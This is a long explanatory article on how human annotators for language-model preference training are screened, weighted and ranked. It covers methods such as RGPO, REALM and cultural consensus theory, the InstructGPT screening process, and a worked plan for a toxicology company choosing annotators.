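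*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons by real people. Its method, RGPO, estimates reliability before training the language model and has no β or reward difference. It fits a Dawid-Skene confusion matrix for each annotator, with three categories: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. An annotator's reliability score is their probability of responding correctly, averaged over the three categories.

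RGPO then drops the comparisons whose most probable category is a tie. For each of the others, it takes the votes for either answer, weights them by reliability, and computes their entropy H. The comparison's weight in training is

(tanh(1 - H) + 1)/2

A unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88. A three-to-two vote among equally reliable people gets 0.51, and an even split gets 0.50. The reduction for disagreement is fairly mild, since an even split still counts more than half as much as a unanimous vote.

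The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 people, some of them subject experts. Huang and colleagues used it to train the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then measured how often the model's answers beat those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
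|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| DPO without the least confident comparisons | 38.67 | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| RGPO | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.40 |

Most of the gain came from the step that estimates the annotators' reliability and the correct categories. But that step also classed 29 per cent of the comparisons as ties and removed them, compared with 12 per cent for an unweighted vote, so some of the improvement may come from training on clearer examples. The test that dropped the comparisons annotators felt least sure about only partly addresses this, because it removed different examples.

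Huang and colleagues also tried a second dataset, a second language model and two alternatives to DPO. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that did badly on the second dataset. There, RGPO raised Llama 3's unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 12 to 26 per cent, still below the 32 per cent the model scored before this training.

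These results concern the trained models, and the reliability scores need more care. On MultiPref, most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8, and those below 0.4 mainly belonged to people who had judged very few comparisons. Rejecting people with low scores would therefore exclude some for lack of data. Huang and colleagues write that the scores account for difficulty, but the model can do this only roughly, by treating close pairs as ties or leaving their category uncertain. Comparing the scores of MultiPref's subject experts with those of its other annotators would be a good check.

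The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgments as one person. They found reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70. Judgments in the same position may come from different people, so these scores can't be used to rank annotators. RGPO weights people in both datasets, and it removes comparisons rather than annotators.

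### Using the language model's own predictions

*REALM* estimates expertise while it fine-tunes a language model. Its items are questions with a fixed set of labels instead of comparisons, but a similar trade-off arises. If the language model gives a label probability p, the chance that an annotator chooses that label is

wp + (1 - w)/K

where w is the annotator's expertise, from 0 to 1, and K is the number of labels. The language model's prediction takes the place of other people's answers, so the method works even if only one person labels each item.

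On three datasets with real annotators of very unequal accuracy, REALM gave the best results in all twelve tests, beating the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. In one test, which involved personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and used one label per comment, it reached 92.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.7 per cent for standard fine-tuning. The annotator pools contained only the most and least accurate workers, for example 150 of each, so REALM would probably help less with an ordinary crowd. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, it made almost no difference.

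With simulated annotators, the method beat standard fine-tuning in 152 of 162 tests, by 5.0 points on average. It estimated expertise poorly on two-option questions, where w and p are hard to separate. For instance, w = 0.5 with p = 0.9 gives the same probability, 0.70, as w = 1 with p = 0.7. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time should have w = 0.8 on these questions, but the estimates for such annotators ranged from 0.28 to 0.44. The method still ranked the annotators in the correct order.

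One of these two-option tests had a single annotator who was right 90 per cent of the time and two who were right only 10 per cent of the time, so reversing those two annotators' answers would have made them 90 per cent accurate. REALM doesn't allow negative expertise, so it gave both annotators a weight of zero instead. With REALM, the largest language model reached 76 per cent accuracy, close to the 78 per cent it achieved with the true labels, while standard fine-tuning fell to 26 per cent.

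TriTrust-PBRL would probably have followed the two annotators who inverted their answers. REALM may have avoided this because its language model could already answer many of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. A pretrained model can therefore help determine which end of a ranking is the top, provided it performs better than chance on the subject. But in toxicology it could also favour applicants who make the same mistakes it does. REALM weights people in all these tests.

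### Selecting users by their choices

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) select people instead of weighting them. They consider chatbot users who occasionally see two responses to their own prompt and pick the better one. Users know what they wanted, but some click at random. Gold labels are impractical because each user writes different prompts.

Cai and Li therefore propose taking the two responses from different models, A and B. If A is stronger, attentive users should prefer its responses more often than careless ones do. The chance that a user prefers A's response is

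½ + η(μ - ½)

where μ is the rate at which fully attentive people prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1. With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks A 74 per cent of the time, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it 55 per cent of the time. The method needs only these choices and never looks at the text of the responses.

Here, different values of μ and η can produce the same choice rate. A user who picks A 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or have an attentiveness of η = 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. This takes far less expert work than an answer key for every user's prompts.

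They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices. They estimated each user's attentiveness with EM, kept the 80 per cent of users with the highest estimates, and trained a language model on those users' comparisons with DPO. The table shows the trained model's win rate against its original version, in per cent.

| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All users | Selected by estimated attentiveness | Selected by true attentiveness |
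|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58 | 64 | 67 |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60 | 64 | 67 |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.50 | 59 | 59 | 67 |

When the same model writes both responses, even a fully attentive user picks each side half the time, so the choices contain no information about attentiveness. Very unequal pairs make careless users easier to spot. For a user with η = 0.5, fifty comparisons give a standard error of about 0.13 at μ = 0.98 and 0.29 at μ = 0.74. However, Cai and Li note that very unequal pairs can be worse for training. Keeping 80 per cent of users worked well when most were attentive, but a stricter cut-off was better when more were careless.

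The simulated users all had the same μ, but real users ask about different things. Someone whose questions the weaker model answers as well as the stronger one would look careless. Someone who always picks the longer response would look attentive if the stronger model tends to write more. A toxicologist who notices that the stronger model got a dose wrong and chooses the other answer would lose credit. The toxicology company could use this method to remove applicants who click at random, but it would be a poor way to tell specialists from other careful readers.

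## Telling low ability from a different opinion

Annotators can disagree with the crowd for different reasons. In a set of toxicity ratings, *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) distinguishes spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret the sentence differently. A ranking that gives each person one score puts all three groups near the bottom. But if the question is whether a joke is offensive, or how blunt an answer should be, the third group may not be mistaken.

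Suppose 100 people compare 60 pairs of AI answers, and each pair has a short answer and a more thorough one. Seventy people always prefer the short answer, and the other 30 always prefer the thorough one. Two people from the same group then agree on every pair, while two people from different groups agree on none. The agreement formula therefore estimates that the 70 are always right and the 30 are always wrong.

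In practice only some comparisons would turn on length. Suppose that in the rest, one answer is plainly wrong and everybody picks the other. The leading eigenvector of the agreement matrix then gives these scores:

| Pairs that turn on length | Agreement between the groups | Score of the 30, if the 70 score 1 | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 60 | 83% | 0.83 | 86.5 | 13.5 |
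| 20 of 60 | 67% | 0.52 | 75.2 | 24.8 |
| 30 of 60 | 50% | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 of 60 | 33% | -0.52 | 75.2 | 24.8 |
| 60 of 60 | 0% | -1 | 100 | 0 |

The 30 come last in every row, so a company hiring the top twenty would hire only people who like short answers. When the choice depends on length in half the pairs, the 30 get the same score as people who guess, even though they agree with each other on every pair.

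A careless annotator can also score well. If the choice in all sixty pairs depends on length, someone who always picks the shorter answer without reading either will score the same as the 70.

HITSnDIFFs would put the two groups at opposite ends of its ranking. Its entropy rule couldn't determine which end is the top, because the members of each group all agree with each other. If people made a few slips, the end with fewer slips would become the top, so the 30 could as easily be ranked above the 70 as below them.

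### Items with better and worse answers

The objection is much weaker when the items have correct answers. Whether a program crashes, a proof is valid, or a given dose of chocolate is dangerous to a small dog is a matter of fact, and someone who gets it wrong is mistaken, however sincerely they hold their view. Most of the toxicology company's questions also have correct answers. Wullschleger and colleagues found that ability estimates for such questions usually change little when the answer key is missing.

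An organiser can also keep matters of opinion out of the screening test. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared how people with different identities rate toxic comments. It used fifty screening questions, and candidates had to get at least 75 per cent right. The questions left out ambiguous examples about the identity groups being studied, so that the screening wouldn't treat one answer to those examples as correct. Similarly, if you drop the length pairs from the example above, all 100 people tie.

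This solution works well when you can tell the two kinds of item apart, but many feedback items mix them. For example, two answers about a poisoned dog might both be correct, but one tells the owner to call a vet immediately and the other explains the toxin first. Experts could reasonably disagree about which is better.

### The single-culture test

Cultural consensus theory, which estimates competence from agreement, has a standard check for whether one answer key fits everyone. Researchers divide the first eigenvalue of the agreement matrix by the second. The first reflects how much of the agreement a single key can explain, and the second reflects the strongest remaining pattern. A ratio of 3 or more is usually taken as evidence of a single culture. The students at Irvine had a ratio of 5.1.

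In the length example, the ratio is 2.3 when half the pairs depend on length, so the test correctly detects that one key isn't enough. But it detects this only when between 21 and 39 of the sixty pairs depend on length. With fewer, the two groups agree too often for the test to detect the split. With more, the groups give nearly opposite answers, and a single key with negative scores for the 30 describes them well. An organiser should therefore look for negative scores as well as a low ratio.

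Some versions of the method make those negative scores positive. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, calculate competence from the absolute value of each person's entry in the leading eigenvector. If the choice depended on length in all sixty pairs, both groups would get the highest possible score.

The test also gives false alarms. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), which calls the threshold a heuristic, reports the ratio for eight datasets:

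| Questions | Ratio |
|---|---|
| State capitals, Princeton | 2.62 |
| Art, MIT | 2.70 |
| State capitals, MIT class | 2.76 |
| Trivia | 2.81 |
| State capitals, MIT lab | 3.32 |
| Skin lesions, 40 malignant and 20 benign | 6.73 |
| Art, Newbury | 8.92 |
| Skin lesions, 40 malignant and 40 benign | 10.26 |

Half of the datasets have a ratio below 3, including two of the three on state capitals, where each question has one correct answer. The consensus model still performed well on them. A low ratio can mean that people know little and the test is short. If 100 people answered sixty two-option questions with a single correct key, and each was right 60 per cent of the time, the ratio would typically be about 1.5.

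A high ratio also doesn't mean that people agree on every item. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), a language model played four different people from each of twenty countries and took sides in 310 scenarios. The median ratio was above 22 with both models tested, and every country passed. But the four personas were split on about a tenth of the scenarios on average, and on as many as a third in one country.

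Even when the data pass the test, a competence score doesn't necessarily measure knowledge. Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, politics, trust and similar subjects. They pooled the responses of people in ten countries with those of ten language models prompted to answer for each country. In some domains the models got higher competence scores than the average resident. Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading this as better cultural knowledge, because the score only measures how closely a respondent's answers match the majority's.

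They also fitted the language models and the people separately. On science and technology, in the more ethnically diverse countries, the models' consensus matched the people's on only 36 per cent of the questions, but the first eigenvalue's share of the total was 20 percentage points higher for the models than for the people. So a panel of language models can look like a strong single culture even when its consensus differs from people's.

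### Models with several abilities

Another approach gives each annotator more than one number. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder et al., 2010) describes each item by several hidden features. An annotator perceives these features with some noise, weighs them in their own way, and says "yes" if the weighted total exceeds a personal threshold. Low skill appears as a high noise level, a different opinion as different weights, and strictness as a high threshold.

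The same idea applies to comparisons. Suppose answer 1 is ahead of answer 2 by 1 point on accuracy and behind by 2 points on detail. An annotator who cares only about accuracy gives answer 1 a lead of 1 and prefers it. One who weighs both equally gives it a lead of 1 - 2 = -1 and prefers answer 2. Neither has made an error, and an organiser could rank both by how little noise their choices contain.

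This requires more data than estimating a single ability. With two features, each applicant has two weights, a threshold and a noise level to estimate from sixty answers. The features also have no names, so someone has to look at the items to tell whether a feature represents accuracy, detail or something else.

With only one feature, the model can't distinguish an adversary from a sincere annotator with the opposite taste, because both would have a weight of -1. *OpinionRank* (2021) reproduces one of Welinder and colleagues' simulations, in which 99 per cent of annotators have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of -1 to represent adversaries.

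Liu and colleagues describe reward models that work similarly, weighting the features of an answer according to information about the annotator. They consider it harder to decide what such a model should estimate. It could be the average preference, the preference of a particular group, each person's own preference, or a compromise that no group finds very bad, and the responses can't determine which to choose.

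### Grouping annotators before ranking them

If there are distinct groups, an organiser can find them first and rank people within each. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) mentions earlier work that searched for the best split of annotators into two groups by their answers. Trying every split is feasible only for a small panel, since 100 people can be divided in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Using the second eigenvector to guide the split is much faster. When 20 of the 60 pairs depend on length, its entries have one sign for the 70 annotators in one group and the opposite sign for the 30 in the other.

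Consensus models can group and rank annotators together. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that allows several answer keys. If you scored the 30 annotators against their own key, they would be as competent as the 70.

You can also start from groups that you already know about, such as age groups. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure whether members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders:

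group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with outsiders

An index of 1 means membership makes no difference. With plain agreement rates, the 30 have an index of 1/0.67 = 1.5 when the choice depends on length in 20 pairs. Thirty guessers would have an index of about 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the index separates a coherent minority from people who choose at random. Prabhakaran and colleagues use several measures of agreement, some corrected for chance. To test whether a result could be luck, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often the shuffled data give a more extreme value.

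Prabhakaran and colleagues found groups with significantly different perspectives in ratings of chatbot safety and of offensive posts. The relevant groups can be hard to guess in advance. The researchers cite a study of safety ratings in which race and gender each made little difference alone, but combinations of the two mattered.

The shuffling test works only for groups defined without looking at the answers. If you form the groups by clustering the responses, their members will agree unusually often by construction, and the test will make even accidental groups look significant. A better approach is to form the groups using half of the items and test them on the other half.

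Even a real group may share a mistake rather than a legitimate opinion. If thirty toxicology applicants all followed an outdated guideline, the company would see the same pattern as in the length example. The company has to look at the questions on which the groups differ to decide whether both answers are defensible.

### Whether the preferences are stable

All these remedies assume that each person has an opinion to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that feedback responses often don't express one. They distinguish four cases:

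- a non-attitude, where the person has no preference but answers because the task requires it;
- a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever happens to stand out;
- a measurement artifact, such as a misread question;
- a genuine preference, which should stay much the same over time and under different wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw part of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the same exchange twice and the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and the categories were assigned partly by judging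 whether the content contained anything to have a preference about.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Three pairs are too few to estimate how common such large differences are in general.

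Repeating a few items therefore lets an organiser check whether each person is consistent with themselves, which measuring agreement between people can't do. In the length example, this check would keep all 100 people and remove the guessers. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) reports a filter of this kind, which excluded people whose probabilities of preferring X to Y and Y to X added up to more than 1.1. It left 29 of 60 annotators, so such a check can remove more than half of them.

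Filtering by consistency can also remove opinions. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. The scale may also contribute, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter would then favour strict annotators partly because of how the scale works. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

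Consistency also doesn't show how annotators understand the question. If one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass a consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, or statistical tests of whether an item works differently for different groups.

### Items, people and task format

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the causes of disagreement in feedback data. They took 720 prompts, each with two responses, from a dataset published by Anthropic. Thirty-three graduate students judged the responses in two formats, rating each one from 1 to 5 and choosing the better of the two. Two students judged each item, and the same students used both formats.

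| Comparison | Same choice | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, choices inferred from ratings | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two people, direct comparison | 59% | 0.40 |
| The same person in both formats | 60% | 0.50 |

Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The students' choices in one format matched their own choices in the other only about as often as two people's choices matched in a direct comparison. An organiser should therefore check how much each annotator's choices vary between formats before concluding that two annotators have different values.

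The students also disagreed about different items in the two formats. The amount of disagreement on an item correlated at only 0.2 between formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when two judgments were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends more on the format and the annotators.

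That conclusion may be too strong. With only two people per item, much of the disagreement on any item is due to chance, so the correlation would be low even if some items were harder to judge. The overlap was also higher than the roughly 0.1 to 0.15 expected by chance, so the items did matter somewhat. To study the effect of annotators, Dsouza and Kovatchev compared people with language models, which agreed with each other more than people did. They didn't look for groups of people with different values, so their study doesn't show how much disagreement comes from such groups.

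### Whom quality filters remove

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured how removing annotators based on their answers affects the opinions in a dataset. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, partly from evidence other than their answers, such as working speed. The spammers were 19 of the 123 raters in DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and 40 of the 207 respondents in a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

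Fleisig and colleagues tested MACE, which models careless answering, and two scores based on agreement with other annotators. On DICES, MACE and one of the agreement scores identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of people. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Once filters removed more than about 5 per cent, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators, and the filters often removed people who disagreed rather than spammers.

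The filters failed partly because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer erratically. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the recognisable ones gave nearly the same answer every time. On items where opinions vary, always giving the most common answer earns a fairly high agreement score. An organiser who picked 20 people out of 100 by their agreement on matters of opinion would remove 80 per cent of them, which is far outside the range in which these filters worked.

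Fleisig and colleagues don't break down the removed people by demographic group. The best evidence on whether filters remove some groups more than others comes from surveys, where the filters are usually attention checks. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found that young, Black, male and less educated respondents were more likely to fail these checks, though later studies don't all agree. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varied with age, gender, education and device, and warn that removing inattentive respondents is likely to bias the sample. Many trap questions also miss most bogus respondents and confuse some legitimate ones, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

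Recruitment rules can exclude people before they answer anything. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a dataset built to capture diverse views of harmful images, with raters balanced by gender, ethnicity and age. Raters still needed at least a technical or community college education and an approval rating of 95 or above from earlier work.

*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) suggests discarding a weighted portion of the data from each demographic group, so that filtering doesn't mainly remove data from one group. There appears to be no published count of how many people agreement-based rankings remove from each group. DICES would be a good place to start counting, because Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, report the demographics of their raters, including the 19 who were rejected.

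## Choosing annotators for a human feedback project

Even with a ranking, the toxicology company has to decide how many questions to ask, where to set the cutoff for hiring, and how to notice if someone it has hired gets worse.

Chen and colleagues proposed HITSnDIFFs partly for this purpose. One of their examples is a person who posts tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, gets poor answers, and wants a better way to pick the top workers than requiring a minimum number of completed tasks. They tested how accurately the method ranks people, but not how good the work is when someone hires by the ranking. No published feedback project appears to have chosen its annotators with HITSnDIFFs.

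### How feedback projects have screened annotators

The best-documented screening is an old one. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI worked with about 40 contractors, whom it found through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, candidates did three kinds of test task:

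- They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- They wrote answers themselves, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.

The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75 per cent agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average rating of 6 for the written answers. They also wanted a diverse group who could recognise sensitive speech, and they made the final choice by judgment, using anonymised results.

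This is gold-label screening with the researchers' own opinions as the answer key. It makes sense when the researchers can tell a good answer from a bad one, which the toxicology company's staff can't. It also favours candidates who happen to share the researchers' views.

Screening didn't produce uniform annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. If every comparison had a correct answer and people erred independently, a typical labeller would be 84 per cent accurate by the agreement formula. Some comparisons were surely matters of taste, so the figure is only a rough guide.

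Much less is public about later models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), which surveys how developers describe their data collection, found no further information on annotators for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as standard screening criteria. The expert criterion is stricter, since developers use it to keep only people who agree closely with experts.

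Some projects have relied more on checking people after hiring them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), 5 per cent of the queries went to five people each, and the project discarded data from workers who did badly on quality-control questions. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, built its benchmark from items on which several trusted labellers agreed. This is an easy way to get an answer key without writing one, but the key will contain any mistakes the trusted labellers share.

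In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers stayed in close contact with the labellers, gave them detailed instructions and commented on their work. The labellers' agreement with the researchers still ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent. Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement from 72 to 77 per cent. It would have risen to 81 per cent if the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, so the labellers probably shared some of them.

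A more recent example is *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere. The researchers hired 46 people to grade how relevant documents were to search queries, and used the grades to test a new metric for search systems, not to train a language model. Each annotator had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject and earned $35 an hour. A separate team handled recruitment and quality control, and could exclude people for failing attention checks or for low agreement with other annotators, but not for reasons connected to the metrics being compared. A feedback project could copy this separation to stop researchers from favouring annotators who give them the results they want.

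The team excluded one annotator, whose 14 reviews would have changed the study's main result only from 72.4 to 72.3 per cent. Averaging mattered much more. It raised the reliability of a document's grade from 0.57 with one annotator to 0.80 with a panel of at least three, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A company that can afford three judgments per item may therefore gain more from averaging them than from removing a few weak annotators, though averaging won't help with toxicology questions if nobody on the panel knows the subject.

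### Golden questions

Projects can also hide items with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be certain, because when a pair of answers divides people evenly, a careful annotator looks the same as one who answers at random. The question should also resemble the rest of the work, so that people behave the same way on both.

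They find candidates by using a reward model to compute the probability that one answer in a pair is better than the other, then keeping the pairs where this probability is closest to 0 or 1. Experts can then check the selected pairs. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded preference over 90 per cent of the time for the 10 per cent of pairs where it was most certain.

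They then recruited 90 people on the platform Prolific, who each saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction, for example to select Response 1.

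| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one golden wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking golden questions identify good annotators better, but the evidence is thin. One wrong answer out of seven changes a score by 14 points, so with 45 people in each condition, a 4-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. The table better supports the weaker claim that people who fail golden questions tend to do worse on the rest of the work.

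The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the experiment measured care rather than expertise. Golden questions like these would catch a toxicologist who had stopped reading the answers, but they couldn't distinguish her from an attentive vet with no training in toxicology. If a general reward model is nearly certain about a pair, judging it correctly probably doesn't take a specialist. The toxicology company would need harder questions to choose its annotators, in addition to golden questions for monitoring those it hires.

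Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, up to about a hundred, partly because annotators can exploit a small set. They also work out how annotators would respond to a bonus that depends on these questions. In their model, the annotator decides how much effort to make, and the company estimates this effort from n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a threshold.

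If the annotator's effort were fixed above the threshold, the chance of an unlucky failure would shrink exponentially as the number of golden questions, n, grew. But a more accurate test lets the annotator ease off, because a safety margin is no longer necessary. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n ln n), so going from 25 golden questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. The bonus can still work, since the company can set the threshold and payments so that the annotator does best by making the effort the company wants. Paying annotators in proportion to their score makes their pay depend less on luck, but gives the company less control over how low their effort falls.

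### Test length and ranking errors

Short tests often rank annotators in the wrong order, even with a perfect answer key. For example, an annotator who is right 80 per cent of the time in the long run can score below one who is right 70 per cent of the time when the company tests them on separate short sets of questions with known answers.

| Known answers per person | Weaker annotator scores higher | Tie | Wrong order, counting a tie as half |
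|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| 40 | 12% | 6% | 15% |
| 60 | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 4% | 2% | 5% |

Smaller differences in accuracy need far longer tests. If two annotators had accuracies of 80 and 75 per cent, their order would still be wrong about 20 per cent of the time after 100 items each. Giving both annotators the same items helps somewhat, because neither can get an easier set.

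A fixed cut-off has the same problem. A project that required 75 per cent agreement on 40 comparisons would admit about 31 per cent of candidates whose long-run agreement was 70 per cent, and reject about 16 per cent of those whose long-run agreement was 80 per cent. This is a good reason to treat such cut-offs as soft, as the InstructGPT researchers did.

*An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how imprecise ability estimates can be in practice. The study examined quick polls from an online orientation programme for interns in India. The researchers used the lecture transcripts to establish correct answers to 539 questions, and fitted a two-parameter item response model to 311,227 responses from 2,373 students.

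Only about 60 per cent of the variance in the ability estimates reflected real differences between students (a reliability of about 0.60). Half the students had answered 36 questions or fewer. The typical standard error was 0.49 and the students' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.74, so the 95 per cent interval for a student with an average estimate would stretch from about the 10th percentile to the 90th. Sharma and colleagues therefore interpret ability only for groups of students, not individuals.

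If the toxicology test had a reliability of 0.60, about 12 or 13 of the 20 highest-ranked applicants would be among the 20 most able, compared with four if the company picked at random. The Spearman-Brown formula is a standard way to predict how reliability changes with test length. By this formula, a test needs 2.7 times as many questions of the same kind to raise its reliability from 0.60 to 0.80, and six times as many to reach 0.90.

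Better questions would also help. The polls were mostly too easy for the students, and 121 of the 539 questions barely separated stronger students from weaker ones. Students tended to answer "true". Of those who had answered at least ten true-false questions, 77 per cent chose "true" more often than "false". As a result, questions were harder when the correct answer was "false": 64 per cent of responses to them were correct, compared with 77 per cent when the answer was "true". A screening test made up mostly of true statements would therefore inflate the scores of people who tend to agree.

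### A qualification round, step by step

The toxicology company could turn a ranking into a decision in six steps. The table separates what the literature supports from what is inference.

| Step | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the items | Sixty questions about realistic toxicology answers | Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend the format of the real work for golden questions; extending this to screening is inference |
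| 2. Connect everyone | All applicants answer the same questions, or sets that overlap | Proofs for the ranking methods require the links; the amount of overlap is inference |
| 3. Rank, with intervals | Run HITSnDIFFs and a fitted item response model | Both methods are published; using them to hire feedback annotators is a proposal |
| 4. Check the direction | Compare the two ends of the ranking on a few known answers | The mathematics requires outside evidence; the number of answers is inference |
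| 5. Set the cut-off | Accept the clear cases and retest the borderline ones | Inference |
| 6. Recheck later | Share some tasks and hide golden questions among the rest | Documented practice |

Questions should be hard enough that a good general vet gets many of them wrong, and the company should leave out matters of opinion. Each question should have at least four options, shuffled for each applicant. A trial with a few dozen people would help find questions that are too easy or too confusing before they affect anyone's chances of being selected.

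With a hundred applicants, it's simplest to give everyone the same sixty questions. If the company worries that applicants will pass on the answers, it could write a hundred questions and give each half of the applicants twenty shared questions and forty of their own. Each half would then give 1,000 answers to the shared questions, enough to compare the two halves' accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

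Before ranking anyone, the company should look for groups of applicants who agree suspiciously often. HITSnDIFFs gives no margins of error, but resampling can supply rough ones. The company draws sixty questions at random from the original sixty, allowing repeats, and reruns the ranking, flipping the order if it comes out reversed. After a thousand reruns, the range that contains 95 per cent of an applicant's ranks is her rough margin of error. An applicant whose rank moves between 5 and 45 needs more questions, whatever her average.

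A few questions with known answers are enough to show which end of the ranking is the top, though far too few to rank individuals. With five such questions, the twenty people at each end give 100 responses per group. If the better group is right 80 per cent of the time and the worse group 60 per cent, and errors are independent, the worse group will score higher only about once in a thousand times. One misleading question could invalidate this calculation, so it would be wise to choose the five from different parts of the subject. If the two groups score about equally, the ranking probably reflects something other than knowledge, and the company shouldn't use it for hiring.

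Known answers can also be wrong. On 90 of the classroom polls, most students disagreed with the key. Sharma and colleagues reread the transcripts and found that the key was right on 62 and wrong on 28. So if the best-ranked applicants agree on an answer that contradicts the key, the company should check the key before marking them down.

On a sixty-question test with a standard error of about 0.3, roughly 16 of the hundred applicants would have estimates within one standard error of the cut-off for the top twenty. The company could accept the applicants above that range, reject those below it, and give the 16 another sixty questions. This would take 960 more answers, compared with 6,000 for retesting everyone, and would reduce the standard error for those 16 to about 0.2.

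The ranking also can't show whether the best applicants are good enough, because it would have a top twenty even if none of the hundred knew much toxicology. The company needs some absolute standard, such as a minimum score on the known answers or a trusted toxicologist's opinion of ten written explanations from each finalist. With twenty-five finalists, reading the explanations would take the toxicologist a few days, which is probably the best use of her time in the whole process.

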